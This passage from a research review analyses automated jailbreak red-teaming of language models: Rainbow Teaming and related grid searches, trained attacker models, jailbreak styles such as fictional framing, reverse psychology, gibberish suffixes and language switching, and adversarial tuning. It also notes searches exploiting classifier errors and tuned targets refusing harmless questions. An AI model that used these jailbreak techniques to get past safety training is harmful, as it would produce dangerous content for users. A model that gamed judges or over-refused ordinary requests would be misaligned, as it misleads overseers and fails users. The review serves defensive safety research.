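The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found for each cell of the grid. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced it to map where good solutions lie across a range of possibilities, whereas an ordinary search returns only the best one. The program repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, alters it, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs in. It stores the new solution there if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one.

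Suppose a small grid holds three attacks, with these harm scores:

| | Fraud | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Misspellings | 0.3 | empty |

The program picks the role-play prompt about fraud and alters it to ask about cybercrime. The new prompt scores 0.6, so it replaces the role-play prompt about cybercrime, which scored 0.4. It also scores twice as high as the misspelled prompt, but doesn't replace it because they belong in different cells. If the program had kept only its three best prompts, the new one would have replaced the misspelled prompt, the only example of its style. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* compares the cells to ecological niches, in which individuals compete with one another but not directly with species in other niches.

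### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of search to jailbreak testing. Its grid has ten types of harm and ten attack styles, including role-play, slang and misspellings. Its mutator, the language model that alters the prompts, is an unmodified Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

Unlike standard MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the destination cell before writing the prompt, and favours cells whose current attacks are weak. The mutator then rewrites an existing prompt to fit that cell, changing the type of harm and then the style. Choosing the cell first stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories and avoids the errors a classifier would make when sorting prompts into cells. However, the search does not check that a prompt filed under slang actually uses slang.

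The judge is another copy of the same model. It compares the target's answers to the new prompt and the current occupant, and the prompt that produced the more harmful answer takes the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores because the search cannot detect improvements once a score reaches its maximum. When they used scores from the safety classifier Llama Guard instead, the grid almost stopped changing once the scores reached 1. The resulting attacks were more successful than those found with the judge when Llama Guard measured success, but less successful when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search had exploited the classifier's errors.

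After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified 92% of the stored prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human judges, since its labels matched human labels 81% of the time on a sample of 100 answers, close to the 83% rate at which people agreed with one another.

Rainbow Teaming's success rates cover only the 100 prompts left in the grid at the end, chosen from at least 32,000 candidates. They are not comparable with the success rates of trained attackers, which count every prompt the attacker writes.

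The search could also choose what to ask for within each type of harm. When Samvelyan and colleagues assigned the search 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, few of its 1,000 prompts worked, even with four tries each. The benchmark's classifier counted 8 successes, covering 7 of the requests, and Llama Guard counted 66, covering 41. PAIR, which refines one prompt at a time, did worse with the same mutator. From its 2,000 prompts, the benchmark's classifier counted 1 success and Llama Guard counted 14. The 92% is therefore good evidence that in most cells Rainbow Teaming can find some harmful request that works, but not that it can get an answer to a request chosen in advance.

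### When one prompt spreads across the grid

Rainbow Teaming was more successful than both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that improved each cell separately. Evidently, an attack that works for one type of harm often works for another after small changes.

The same adaptability threatens variety, because slightly altered copies of one strong prompt can replace the prompts in other cells. Rainbow Teaming therefore rejects any new prompt worded too much like the prompt it came from, which removes about 24% of candidates. Without this filter, the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

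The filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so prompts in different cells can still resemble each other, and coverage would not reveal this. *T-MAP* therefore also measures how much the stored attacks differ in wording, meaning and the actions they cause an agent to take.

### Keeping many prompts in each cell

Storing one prompt per cell also discards useful attacks, since the tenth-best role-play prompt about fraud may exploit a different weakness from the best. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, keep every prompt that scores above a threshold. If $G[z]$ is the set of prompts stored in cell $z$, and $f(x)$ is the judge's estimated probability that the answer to prompt $x$ is unsafe, the update for a batch of new prompts $X$ is

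$$G[z]\leftarrow G[z]\cup\{x\in X: f(x)>0.6\}.$$

Scoring each prompt separately also saves computation. With 20 new prompts and 50 stored ones, the judge gives 20 scores instead of making 1,000 pairwise comparisons.

RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts against Ministral-8B, while Rainbow Teaming can store 100. Dang and colleagues report a diversity score (1 minus Self-BLEU) of about 0.84 for both methods, but they calculated RainbowPlus's score from a version that kept only the best prompt in each cell. Readers therefore can't tell from this score whether the other 10,000 or so prompts contain new ideas or rewordings.

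Scoring prompts separately also brings back the risk that Samvelyan and colleagues found when they used Llama Guard's scores. RainbowPlus searches with a small Llama Guard model and measures success with a larger one from the same family, so a response that both models wrongly judge harmful would count as a success.

When Dang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming, its success rates were 3% to 64%, far below the original 92% to 98%. Their setup lists a mutator with 3 billion parameters, whereas the original had 70 billion. The target models, starting prompts and number of rounds also differed, so the mutator may not explain the whole gap. But the result fits Kwon and colleagues' complaint that evolutionary methods rely on frozen language models to write their attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues also withheld the mutator's instructions to prevent misuse, which makes their method hard to reproduce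 exactly.

On the 400 requests in HarmBench, RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 target models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest competing method. A request counted as a success if any prompt made from it worked. Ten of the targets were small open models, and two were commercial. RainbowPlus succeeded on 29% of requests against GPT-4o Mini, one of the commercial models. Against the other, GPT-4.1 Nano, it succeeded on 6%, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

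### Training attackers to fill the grid

Wang and colleagues bring the grid into the training of attacker models. Their attacker receives an instruction that names a type of harm $c$ and a style $s$. Its reward for a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x;c,s)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y)\big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the harm score of the target's answer $y$. The other two factors are a classifier's probability that the attack involves the requested type of harm and a language model's probability that it uses the requested style.

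Suppose the instruction asks for a fraud prompt in slang. A plainly worded prompt with a harm score of 0.95 might have a probability of 0.9 for fraud but only 0.05 for slang, and multiplying the three gives a reward of about 0.04. A slang prompt with a lower harm score of 0.6, and probabilities of 0.9 for fraud and 0.8 for slang, would get 0.43. The attacker therefore gets little reward for repeating its most reliable attack under every instruction.

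Wang and colleagues train four small attackers at once with the flow method, and each specialises in some of the 11 styles. Every 400 updates, the program reassigns the styles based on which ones each attacker tends to produce. Each of the grid's 154 cells also has its own store of prompts for replay, so successful attacks in one cell cannot displace those in another.

The share of the grid that each method covered was:

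| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Flow training | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning with the cell named, no reinforcement learning | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Fine-tuning an attacker on prompts labelled with their cells was enough to match or exceed the coverage of ordinary flow training, so much of the benefit seems to come from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. Using four attackers matters less, since two covered 96% of the grid against Gemma.

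The full method mainly filled more cells and did not make the attacks in them stronger. Dividing the total harm score by the number of covered cells gives averages of 0.62 to 0.86 for Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming and 0.67 to 0.82 for flow training.

The comparison favours the full method because its reward uses the same categories as the coverage measure, although it still led when another language model reassigned the styles. Rainbow Teaming was at a particular disadvantage because it started from raw benchmark prompts that covered 11% to 13% of the grid, while the trained attackers started from an improved set that covered 32% to 37%. The model that checked styles may also have placed some of Rainbow Teaming's prompts outside their intended cells.

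One of the 11 styles is an undisguised request, so up to 14 of the 154 cells can be filled without any jailbreak technique.

### Evolving strategies instead of wording

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) reduces the dependence on a mutator by evolving a short description of each attack. The description names a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding (such as a simple cipher) and a persona. The program changes one or more of these elements, or combines two descriptions, then uses templates to turn the result into a prompt. Because each prompt is built from its description, the strategy label is correct and a safety team can see at once what each attack does.

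The grid has six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length, which makes 216 cells. For most targets, the search ran for 30 generations of 30 attacks. It filled 36 cells, or about 17% of the grid, and coverage stopped growing after about 20 generations. Some cells may be impossible to fill, because a prompt's length depends largely on its template.

It is unclear whether evolution is necessary with so few elements. The same 900 attempts could test each of the 36 pairs of strategy and encoding 25 times. Evolution would be more useful if the list of elements were much longer, or if the second strategies and personas made a large difference.

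The best attacks scored 0.8 out of 1 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. No attack against Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.4, the score for an ambiguous answer. Mitra suggests that uniformly ambiguous answers leave the search with no direction in which to improve, but concedes that a larger search might have succeeded.

These scores are weak evidence of harm. The judge only looked for phrases typical of refusals, and it misclassified about 12% of the 50 answers Mitra checked by hand. Every attack also carried the same vague placeholder request, so a model could comply fully without producing anything dangerous. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses a similar grid with actual HarmBench requests and a language model as the judge. Its grid varies type of harm instead of prompt length, and each search is repeated with three random seeds.

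### Groups without a fixed grid

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, let the groups form during the search instead of listing them in advance. Their program sorts similar prompts into "species" and uses the species to choose which prompts to alter or combine, so that one successful family does not supply all the new prompts. Someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

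They tried two measures of similarity, embedding distance and a language model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. They also tried two grouping rules. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' highest-scoring member. Under the chain rule, prompts can join through a series of close neighbours, so two members may have little in common.

Each setup had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, all starting from the same 50 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B wrote both the attacks and the answers, and a moderation classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1. The medians across the ten runs were:

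| How the program formed species | Average score of the best 50 prompts | Number of species |
|---|---|---|
| No species | 0.60 | – |
| Embeddings, leader rule | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings, chain rule | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, leader rule | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication, chain rule | 0.80 | 2 |

The chain rule had higher medians than the leader rule, but the 95% intervals for the differences included zero. In every setup, the best prompts also became more alike during the search.

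The number of species was a poor indicator of the search's success. The implication measure with the chain rule put nearly all grouped prompts in one species, yet its best prompts scored as highly as those from the embedding setup, which produced 55 species. But the embedding setup's 21 species that scored above 0.9 covered 20 topics. With the implication measure, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9 but covered only seven topics, and about half of these prompts were linked to a single starting prompt.

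These groups mostly reflect what the prompts ask for, as expected from Song and colleagues' finding about embedding distance, so removing the grid does not by itself uncover unnamed attack styles. The experiment also did not include a MAP-Elites run, so it cannot show whether species work better or worse than a grid.

### Known styles and unknown ones

The strongest reason to use a grid is that its results are easy to act on. A developer can tell what to fix from learning that role-play attacks succeed for nine out of ten types of harm, but not from a mean embedding distance of 0.5. A grid also shows gaps and lets a developer compare models on the same list. According to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computer-science laboratory Loria, Meta used Rainbow Teaming to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3. Damianakis and Psounis note that coverage has since become an explicit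 objective in tests of agents.

An empty or weak cell may mean that the target resists that style, or that the mutator is bad at writing it. In Rainbow Teaming, each style needed its own hand-written examples for the mutator, so a poor set of examples could make a model look safe. Testing the same cell with another mutator, or with prompts written by people, would help show which explanation is right.

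Each attribute added to a grid multiplies the number of cells to search. Adding ten languages to a grid of ten styles and ten types of harm raises the number of cells from 100 to 1,000, and adding ten ranges of prompt length raises it to 10,000. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, identify this exponential growth as the main drawback of MAP-Elites.

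A full grid also cannot guarantee that the target is safe from other attacks, even within the listed styles. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes this argument about models that grade the steps of a solution, but it applies equally to jailbreaks. A worst-case guarantee would require a way to measure the distance between any two attacks and a limit on how far any possible attack could be from one the search had tested, and a grid of named categories provides neither.

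Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both acknowledge that fixed categories are a limitation. One alternative is to let the list grow, as *TreeTeaming* (2026) does for attacks on models that process images and text. A language model receives a tree of known strategies, with their success rates and usual causes of failure, and proposes a strategy that differs from them all. This could add styles that the designers overlooked, but the language model may still suggest only ideas close to those it learned in training.

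A grid is therefore a good way to check known weaknesses systematically, but a tester also needs another method to look for unknown ones. To test whether a growing list can find new styles, a researcher could leave a known, effective style out of the starting list and see whether the search rediscovers it.

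## Which jailbreak styles do diversity-seeking attackers find?

Of four well-known jailbreak styles, fictional framing is the only one that trained attackers clearly find without being told to use it, and they find it even when rewarded only for success. There is no clear evidence that an entropy, flow or novelty objective has led an attacker to the other three, which are reverse psychology, gibberish suffixes and switching languages. This is partly because the usual judges, style labels and fluency terms can hide or remove these styles.

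### What would count as a discovery

Most jailbreak styles fit one of two explanations, usually credited to Wei and colleagues (2023). In the first, *competing objectives*, a prompt can set a model's training to follow instructions and write fluently against its training to refuse. Lee and colleagues note that people found the first jailbreaks by exploiting such conflicts through manual trial and error. In the second, the model can understand some kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. Both causes are presumed, because a successful attack does not by itself show why it worked.

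To credit a diversity objective with finding a style, a researcher would need an attacker whose instructions, starting examples and reward do not name that style. The reward would have to favour variety, and someone would have to label the results. No study meets all of these conditions:

- Tava gave the attacker no descriptions or examples of styles and labelled its successes, but rewarded only success.
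- Song and colleagues rewarded variety, but the reward used a list of seven style families, including "role and scene manipulation" and "obfuscation and encoding".
- Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the attacker a written attack strategy, and part of its reward depended on following that strategy.
- Lee and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues trained attackers with flow objectives that named no styles, but they printed examples instead of counting styles.

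### Role-play and fictional framing

Role-play prompts give the target model a character to act out, and fictional framing presents the harmful request as material for a story. Both are usually explained as cases of competing objectives, because helping with fiction is normally legitimate and refusing to would make a model less useful.

Tava's experiment has the clearest evidence of discovery. The table shows how the labels of successful attacks changed, pooled over three training runs:

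| Style label | Untrained attacker (20 successes) | First three updates (541) | Last three updates (5,616) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or hypothetical | 0% | 14% | 63% |
| Change of format, including translation | 65% | 53% | 16% |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| Harmless-looking backstory | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Role-play | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Disguised wording or encoding | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
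| Claims of authority | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

When Tava divided the attacks into short, medium and long ones, fiction's share rose in every group, from 11–16% to 62–70%, so longer prompts do not explain the rise.

Role-play stayed rare, and its share never exceeded 9.3% in any update. The labels may understate it because each attack received only one, so a story that also gave the target a character would count as either a story or role-play, but not both.

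Tava also warns that the judge's scoring may have contributed to the shift. A story about a crime can sound harmful without containing anything a criminal could use, and a judge that scored such stories highly would lead the attacker to use more fiction. No person checked the answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers also settled on thrillers and crime novels, and the entropy bonus mostly added professional pretexts. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which reinforces any framing that works reliably. The written strategy could also have steered the attacker towards fiction, so their samples are weaker evidence than Tava's that attackers discover these styles on their own.

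Song and colleagues found that fiction works much better on some models than on others. They replayed the same attacks on several frontier models and labelled the successes using the separate list of 397 styles. Fiction that masks a request's purpose was the most common successful style against GPT-5-mini, while drawing out instructions step by step was the most common against Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the attacks were the same, these differences reflect the targets more than the attacker. The ten most common styles made up only 47% to 55% of style uses on each model, so an attacker limited to fiction would have missed much of what worked.

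The examples also show how much the apparent variety of styles depends on the labels. Song and colleagues print the openings of five attacks that make the same request about bank fraud. They describe the variation as more than a change of words, since the openings include a story, an essay and several impersonations. But all five centre on an imagined fraudster, and a coarser set of labels could place most of them under fiction.

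Flow-trained attackers have produced little that resembles these framings. The examples Kwon and colleagues print are plain requests and requests for comic slogans. Ozcam and colleagues print ten prompts from their flow-trained attackers, including requests for a song, a scenario and a politician's speech. Asking for a song changes the form of the answer but does little to hide its purpose. The starting data may explain the difference. Kwon and colleagues first trained their attacker on public collections of harmful requests, and an attacker that starts from direct requests may succeed often enough without learning to disguise them. Ozcam and colleagues also added 600 manipulated prompts of their own to the starting data, so any disguises their attacker used might have come from those prompts.

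Kwon and colleagues explain that Jailbreak-R1, the attacker they used for comparison, is instructed by default to set up scenarios. The scenarios in its prompts are therefore not a discovery either.

### Reverse psychology

A prompt that uses reverse psychology asks for the opposite of what the attacker wants. The attacker may claim to want to avoid or prevent something, hoping the answer will describe how to do it. The likely weakness is again competing objectives, because warning people about a danger is helpful, but a useful warning can contain some of the same information as a harmful answer.

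None of these studies shows a trained attacker finding reverse-psychology attacks, but their labels could easily have missed them. Tava's list has no entry for reverse psychology, and the labelling method accepted any description that was even loosely similar, so such an attack would probably have counted as a harmless-looking backstory or a hypothetical. Reverse psychology is not named among Song and colleagues' seven training families either, although their "logical exploits" family might include it.

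The closest examples to reverse psychology come from Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker with the entropy bonus. Some of its prompts presented the request as part of a security-awareness course or a training exercise. Like many reverse-psychology prompts, these claim a protective purpose, but they ask openly for the harmful material, so "professional pretext" is a better label.

A more careful search for reverse psychology would take little work. Researchers who have kept their attackers' successful prompts could add a label for it, classify the prompts again, and have people read the matches. If they found the style, they could compare its frequency with and without the diversity objective.

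### Gibberish suffixes

A gibberish suffix is a string of tokens with no readable meaning, placed after an ordinary harmful request. Safety training contains little text like this, and the usual explanation for why these suffixes work is that the training does not generalize to them. Competing objectives may also contribute. The standard search looks for suffixes that make the target begin its answer by agreeing, and a model trained to write coherent text tends to continue as it began.

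Researchers disagree about how to treat gibberish in automated testing. Kwon and colleagues consider it noise that the judge mistakenly gives moderate scores. Their flow attackers found no successful attacks when trained on the judge's score alone.

Other work shows that some nonsense strings do change the target's behaviour. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for the small open model Gemma2-2B-it, each optimised on a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on between 20% and 60%. A suffix that had only triggered a judging error on one request would be unlikely to produce harmful answers to so many others.

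Just before a chat model answers, it processes a few fixed formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens, previously successful attacks consistently failed. They then took 300 pairs, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request, and copied the model's internal signals at these tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

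The measurements suggest that the suffix displaces the harmful request's influence. The suffix influenced the last formatting token more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text did, including a hand-written jailbreak, while the request's influence almost disappeared in some layers. Weakening this effect at least halved the attacks' success, with little loss of usefulness.

Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the model to begin with agreement and again blocked the same flow of information. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix must do more than produce an agreeable opening.

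These findings are compatible with Kwon and colleagues' results because the two groups studied different kinds of gibberish. Ben-Tov and colleagues attached nonsense to a clear harmful request and used the target's gradients to find strings that worked. Kwon and colleagues' attacker wrote the whole prompt and learned only from scores. A completely meaningless prompt contains no harmful request for the target to answer, so a moderate score is probably a mistake. An attacker without gradients is also far more likely to find the many strings that earn a moderate score by mistake than the few that work.

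A tester can distinguish the two cases with a controlled comparison. Suppose the target gives a harmful answer to a plain request in 2 of 100 attempts, and no more often when a random string follows the request. If a particular string raises the number to 40, and people who read the answers agree that they are harmful, the string affects the target. If the judge instead gives a score of about 0.25 with any string, and the answers are refusals or nonsense, the judge's scoring is wrong. The tester can also try the string on other requests, and show the judge only the plain request and the target's answer so that the string cannot influence the score directly.

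A fluency term removes both kinds of gibberish because it depends only on how likely the prompt is under the reference model. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens, each with a log-probability of −12. If the reward includes the prompt's probability under the reference model, as in Lee and colleagues' method, adding the suffix divides that part of the reward by $e^{240}$, or about $10^{104}$. No improvement in the judge's score is likely to make up for this. The suffix would also fail Kwon and colleagues' fluency floor, so the prompt would get almost no reward even if the attack always worked.

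The floor allows small amounts of odd text, and Kwon and colleagues say the number of tokens averaged controls how much. When they averaged only one or four tokens, the attacker avoided unusual words and proper names as well as gibberish. When they kept averaging seven tokens but lowered the cutoff to −20 or below, the attacker found no successful prompts, much as it had without a floor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a milder penalty for incoherence. Their judge marks each prompt out of ten for faithfulness to the request, $f$, for following the assigned strategy, $c$, and for coherence, $h$. The prompt's score is $f(c+h)/200$. A prompt with full marks for faithfulness and strategy but zero for coherence scores 0.5, compared with 1 if it is also fully coherent. It can still earn the separate and more heavily weighted reward for a harmful answer, so the penalty discourages gibberish without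 ruling it out.

Lee and colleagues give a practical reason to exclude gibberish, which is that simple filters can block prompts that do not look like natural language. A developer who relies on this argument needs to run such a filter in the deployed product. Otherwise, they should test gibberish suffixes separately with a gradient search, because a search with a strong fluency term will not find them even if the target is vulnerable.

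### Other languages

A multilingual attack translates a harmful request or mixes several languages in one prompt. It presumably works because safety training did not cover such inputs. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, explain that most safety training had focused on English, so a model might refuse a request in English but answer it in Spanish. They translated 745 harmful questions to build a test in nine languages. Further training on data from this test reduced the success of attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B by 96.2%. This is consistent with their explanation, but because the training data came from the same test, it is unclear how well the improvement would extend to other languages.

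Researchers chose the languages in that test. Ozcam and colleagues also chose the language for their Turkish attacker, which they trained on a Turkish translation of the English starting data. Its success shows that flow training can work in Turkish, but not that a search starting in English would find Turkish prompts.

Tava's attackers could have discovered translation without the results showing it, because the label for a change of format covers translations, summaries, lists and code, and nobody counted translations separately. The label accounted for 65% of the untrained attacker's successes and later fell to 16%, so if the attackers did use translation, training on success probably reduced its share.

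A reference model built for English can make an attacker miss multilingual jailbreaks, because the fluency term scores an unfamiliar language much as it scores gibberish. Suppose the model gives an English request of 20 tokens an average log-probability of −3 per token, for a total of −60. The same request in another language might take 30 tokens at an average of −6, for a total of −180. If both versions worked equally well, an attacker trained with Lee and colleagues' reward would, at the optimum, write the English one $e^{120}$, or about $10^{52}$, times as often. A fluency floor could also reject a natural sentence if its seven least likely tokens had an average log-probability of −11 under an English-centred model.

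The judge can also keep a language out of the attacks found. If it fails to recognise harmful answers in Russian, attacks that produce such answers earn no reward, and the attacker learns to avoid them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the target alongside the attacker, they guarded against a related problem, in which the target evades the judge by switching languages. They gave the target no reward if the request was in English but more than 30% of the letters in its answer were non-Latin. This rule would catch Russian or Chinese, but not Turkish or Spanish, which use the Latin alphabet.

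Errors by the judge can also make a model look weaker in other languages than it is. A judge that looks for English refusal phrases would miss a refusal in Turkish and could count the attack as a success. An embedding model that handles Turkish poorly might place a translation far from the original, and a novelty reward would then treat the translation as a new idea. It might also place all Turkish sentences close together, which would make varied attacks look repetitive and could partly explain why Ozcam and colleagues found the Turkish attacks more alike than the English ones.

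Their results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. They trained attackers with either Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard as the judge, keeping the attacker and target models the same. In Turkish, the attacks from the Llama Guard attacker were more successful but less varied than those from the Qwen3Guard attacker, while in English the reverse was true. The judges may have guided the search differently, or one may have been more lenient in a particular language. If each attacker's final success was measured with the same judge used to train it, the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

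To check for these errors, a tester could translate a sample of answers into English and have the judge score both versions. A large difference would suggest a problem with the judge or the translation, and a fluent speaker could determine which. The tester could also run ordinary, harmless sentences in each language through the reference model, then set a fluency floor for each language that those sentences pass.

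## Does training on varied attacks make a model harder to jailbreak?

In experiments on small open models, training a target to refuse a varied set of working attacks made it much more resistant to other automated attackers. However, most of these experiments changed the number of working attacks as well as their variety, and few checked whether the target also began refusing harmless requests. Tuned models also resist old attacks far better than attacks found by a new search.

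### The cross-attack test

The cross-attack test measures whether training a model on one method's attacks protects it against another's. Researchers collect attacks from method A, pair each one with a refusal, and fine-tune a copy of the target model on the pairs. They then attack that copy with method B, and repeat the test with the methods swapped. If B still succeeds against the copy trained on A's attacks, but A fails against the copy trained on B's, B has probably found most of the target's weaknesses that A found and some that A missed.

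Kwon and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 1,024 prompts per attacker. The success rates, averaged over three trials, were:

| Attacker | Original target | Tuned on earlier flow attacks | Tuned on Jailbreak-R1 attacks | Tuned on Rainbow Teaming attacks | Tuned on Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier flow method | 94% | 4.7% | 20% | 64% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
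| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 22.5% | 56% | 83% | 0.8% |

Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time against a target model tuned on the earlier flow method's attacks, and it found 43 unique attacks, compared with 134 on the original target. When the target was instead tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, the earlier method succeeded 0.03% of the time, or once in three trials of 1,024 prompts each.

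Jailbreak-R1 is a useful test of whether the defense generalizes, because neither flow method produced its attacks. Tuning the target model on attacks from the earlier flow method cut Jailbreak-R1's success rate from 7.4% to 3.0%. Tuning on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks cut it to 0.6%, almost as low as tuning on Jailbreak-R1's own attacks.

The number of distinct attacks in the tuning data explains only part of the table. Jailbreak-R1 found 75 unique attacks and the earlier flow method only 18, yet tuning on Jailbreak-R1's attacks gave much less protection against Stable-GFlowNet. A likely reason is that the two flow methods produce similar attacks. Kwon and colleagues trained both against this target with the same judge, whereas Jailbreak-R1's developers trained it on other models. Tuning may protect best against attacks that resemble the tuning data.

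The number of distinct attacks also differed. Kwon and colleagues gave each copy about 900 attacks, but for methods with few successes they reached that number by duplicating attacks. Jailbreak-R1's 75 or so successes each appeared about 12 times. Rainbow Teaming may have had even fewer distinct attacks, because another table in the paper lists only 38 successes for it, less than 4% of 1,024 prompts, which conflicts with the 66% above.

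### One attack, repeated a thousand times

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma-2b-it, using 1,024 prompts from each attacker. They instructed the model to refuse each prompt and used its refusals as the training answers. The table below shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded against the tuned copies. Multiplying each attacker's original success rate by 1,024 gives a rough count of the working prompts in its tuning set.

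| Source of the tuning prompts | Working prompts in the set | Two-stage flow attacks | Flow training only | Untrained GPT-2 shown examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 85% | 12% | 18% |
| REINFORCE | about 1,010, nearly identical | 81% | 11% | 17% |
| Untrained GPT-2 shown examples | about 190 | 83% | 11% | 15% |
| Flow training only | about 120 | 88% | 11% | 18% |
| Two-stage flow training | about 870 | 4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

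The comparison between REINFORCE and the two-stage attacker is the most informative because most prompts in both sets worked. Tuning on REINFORCE's near-copies hardly changed the target's resistance to any of the three attackers. Tuning on the two-stage attacks cut the success of the other two attackers by more than 90%, even though neither supplied any of the tuning prompts. This is good evidence that training on repeats of one working attack is not enough. But it compares almost no variety with a lot, so it provides little evidence about the gain from, say, doubling the number of attack styles.

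The other rows suggest that the success of the training attacks also matters. Tuning on the flow-only attacker's prompts reduced that attacker's success rate only from 11.6% to 11.1%. The model already refused most of those prompts, so it may have had little to learn from them.

Lee and colleagues also list results for tuning on the novelty-trained attacker's prompts, but these are hard to trust. The figures for both flow attackers match the untuned model's exactly, including the standard deviations, yet in the same row REINFORCE's success rate drops to zero, from 98% against the untuned model.

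### Better defended, or just quicker to refuse?

Yun and colleagues found that tuning on REINFORCE's repetitive attacks raised the share of two-stage flow attacks that targets blocked from 3% to 63%, averaged over four targets. Tuning on the more varied attacks from the novelty-trained attacker did no better, at 61%. Targets tuned on two-stage flow attacks blocked 84% of the novelty-trained attacker's attacks, and those tuned on REINFORCE's attacks blocked 83%.

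These results do not fit a simple rule that more variety gives more protection, possibly because the targets became more likely to refuse in general. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score in any cross-attack test.

Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues' own method, gave the strongest protection. Targets tuned on its attacks blocked at least 99% of every attacker's prompts on average. But some of the attacks it collected are requests a model should answer. The printed examples include the tetanus question mentioned earlier, one about Spain's assault laws, and one about keeping other people off a computer network. The judge classed the answers as harmful, so a target tuned on such prompts learns to refuse harmless questions, and the test counts each refusal as a successful defence.

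A model could learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble the training attacks, and the usual checks would miss it. Yun and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Kwon and colleagues all found that tuning barely changed scores on tests of knowledge or reasoning. In Kwon and colleagues' paper, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 60.4% to between 60.1% and 60.2%. They reasonably take this as a sign that the model does not refuse everything, but exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests. Four of the seven attacks on Gemma-2b-it printed in Lee and colleagues' paper begin with the word "Research", and a model that had learned to refuse any request with that opening could still do well on an exam.

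### Old attacks and a new search

In these cross-attack tests, the attackers had finished learning before the researchers tuned the final target, whereas a real attacker can keep adapting. Samvelyan and colleagues measured how much this continued adaptation matters.

Rainbow Teaming ran its search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which produced 1,500 prompts. It then tuned the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs, using refusals written by a larger Llama model, and kept the other 300 prompts for testing. GPT-4 judged that 92% of the test prompts worked before tuning and 0.3% afterwards. But in a new search of 2,000 rounds against the tuned model, 39% of the resulting prompts worked.

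Tuning therefore made the model harder to attack, since a search of the same length had succeeded 92% of the time against the original. But a developer who tested only with the 300 reserved prompts would have concluded that the model was almost immune. Those prompts came from the same search method and grid of styles as the training data, so they could show only that the model had learned to refuse familiar kinds of attack.

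The tuned model also blocked PAIR, the method that refines one prompt at a time, but this is weaker evidence because PAIR had rarely succeeded even before tuning. Tuning seems to have made the model only slightly less helpful in ordinary use. Its average helpfulness score from a reward model fell from 0.518 to 0.513, which Samvelyan and colleagues attribute to tuning on only adversarial prompts.

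They did not tune another copy of the model on a repetitive set of attacks, so their experiment supports tuning on what a search finds but cannot show that the variety of the prompts caused the improvement. They expect further rounds of searching and tuning to make the model more robust still.

### Training the attacker and target together

Co-training lets the attacker keep adapting while the target learns. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, switches between training the attacker and training the target every few steps. The target earns reward for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests helpfully.

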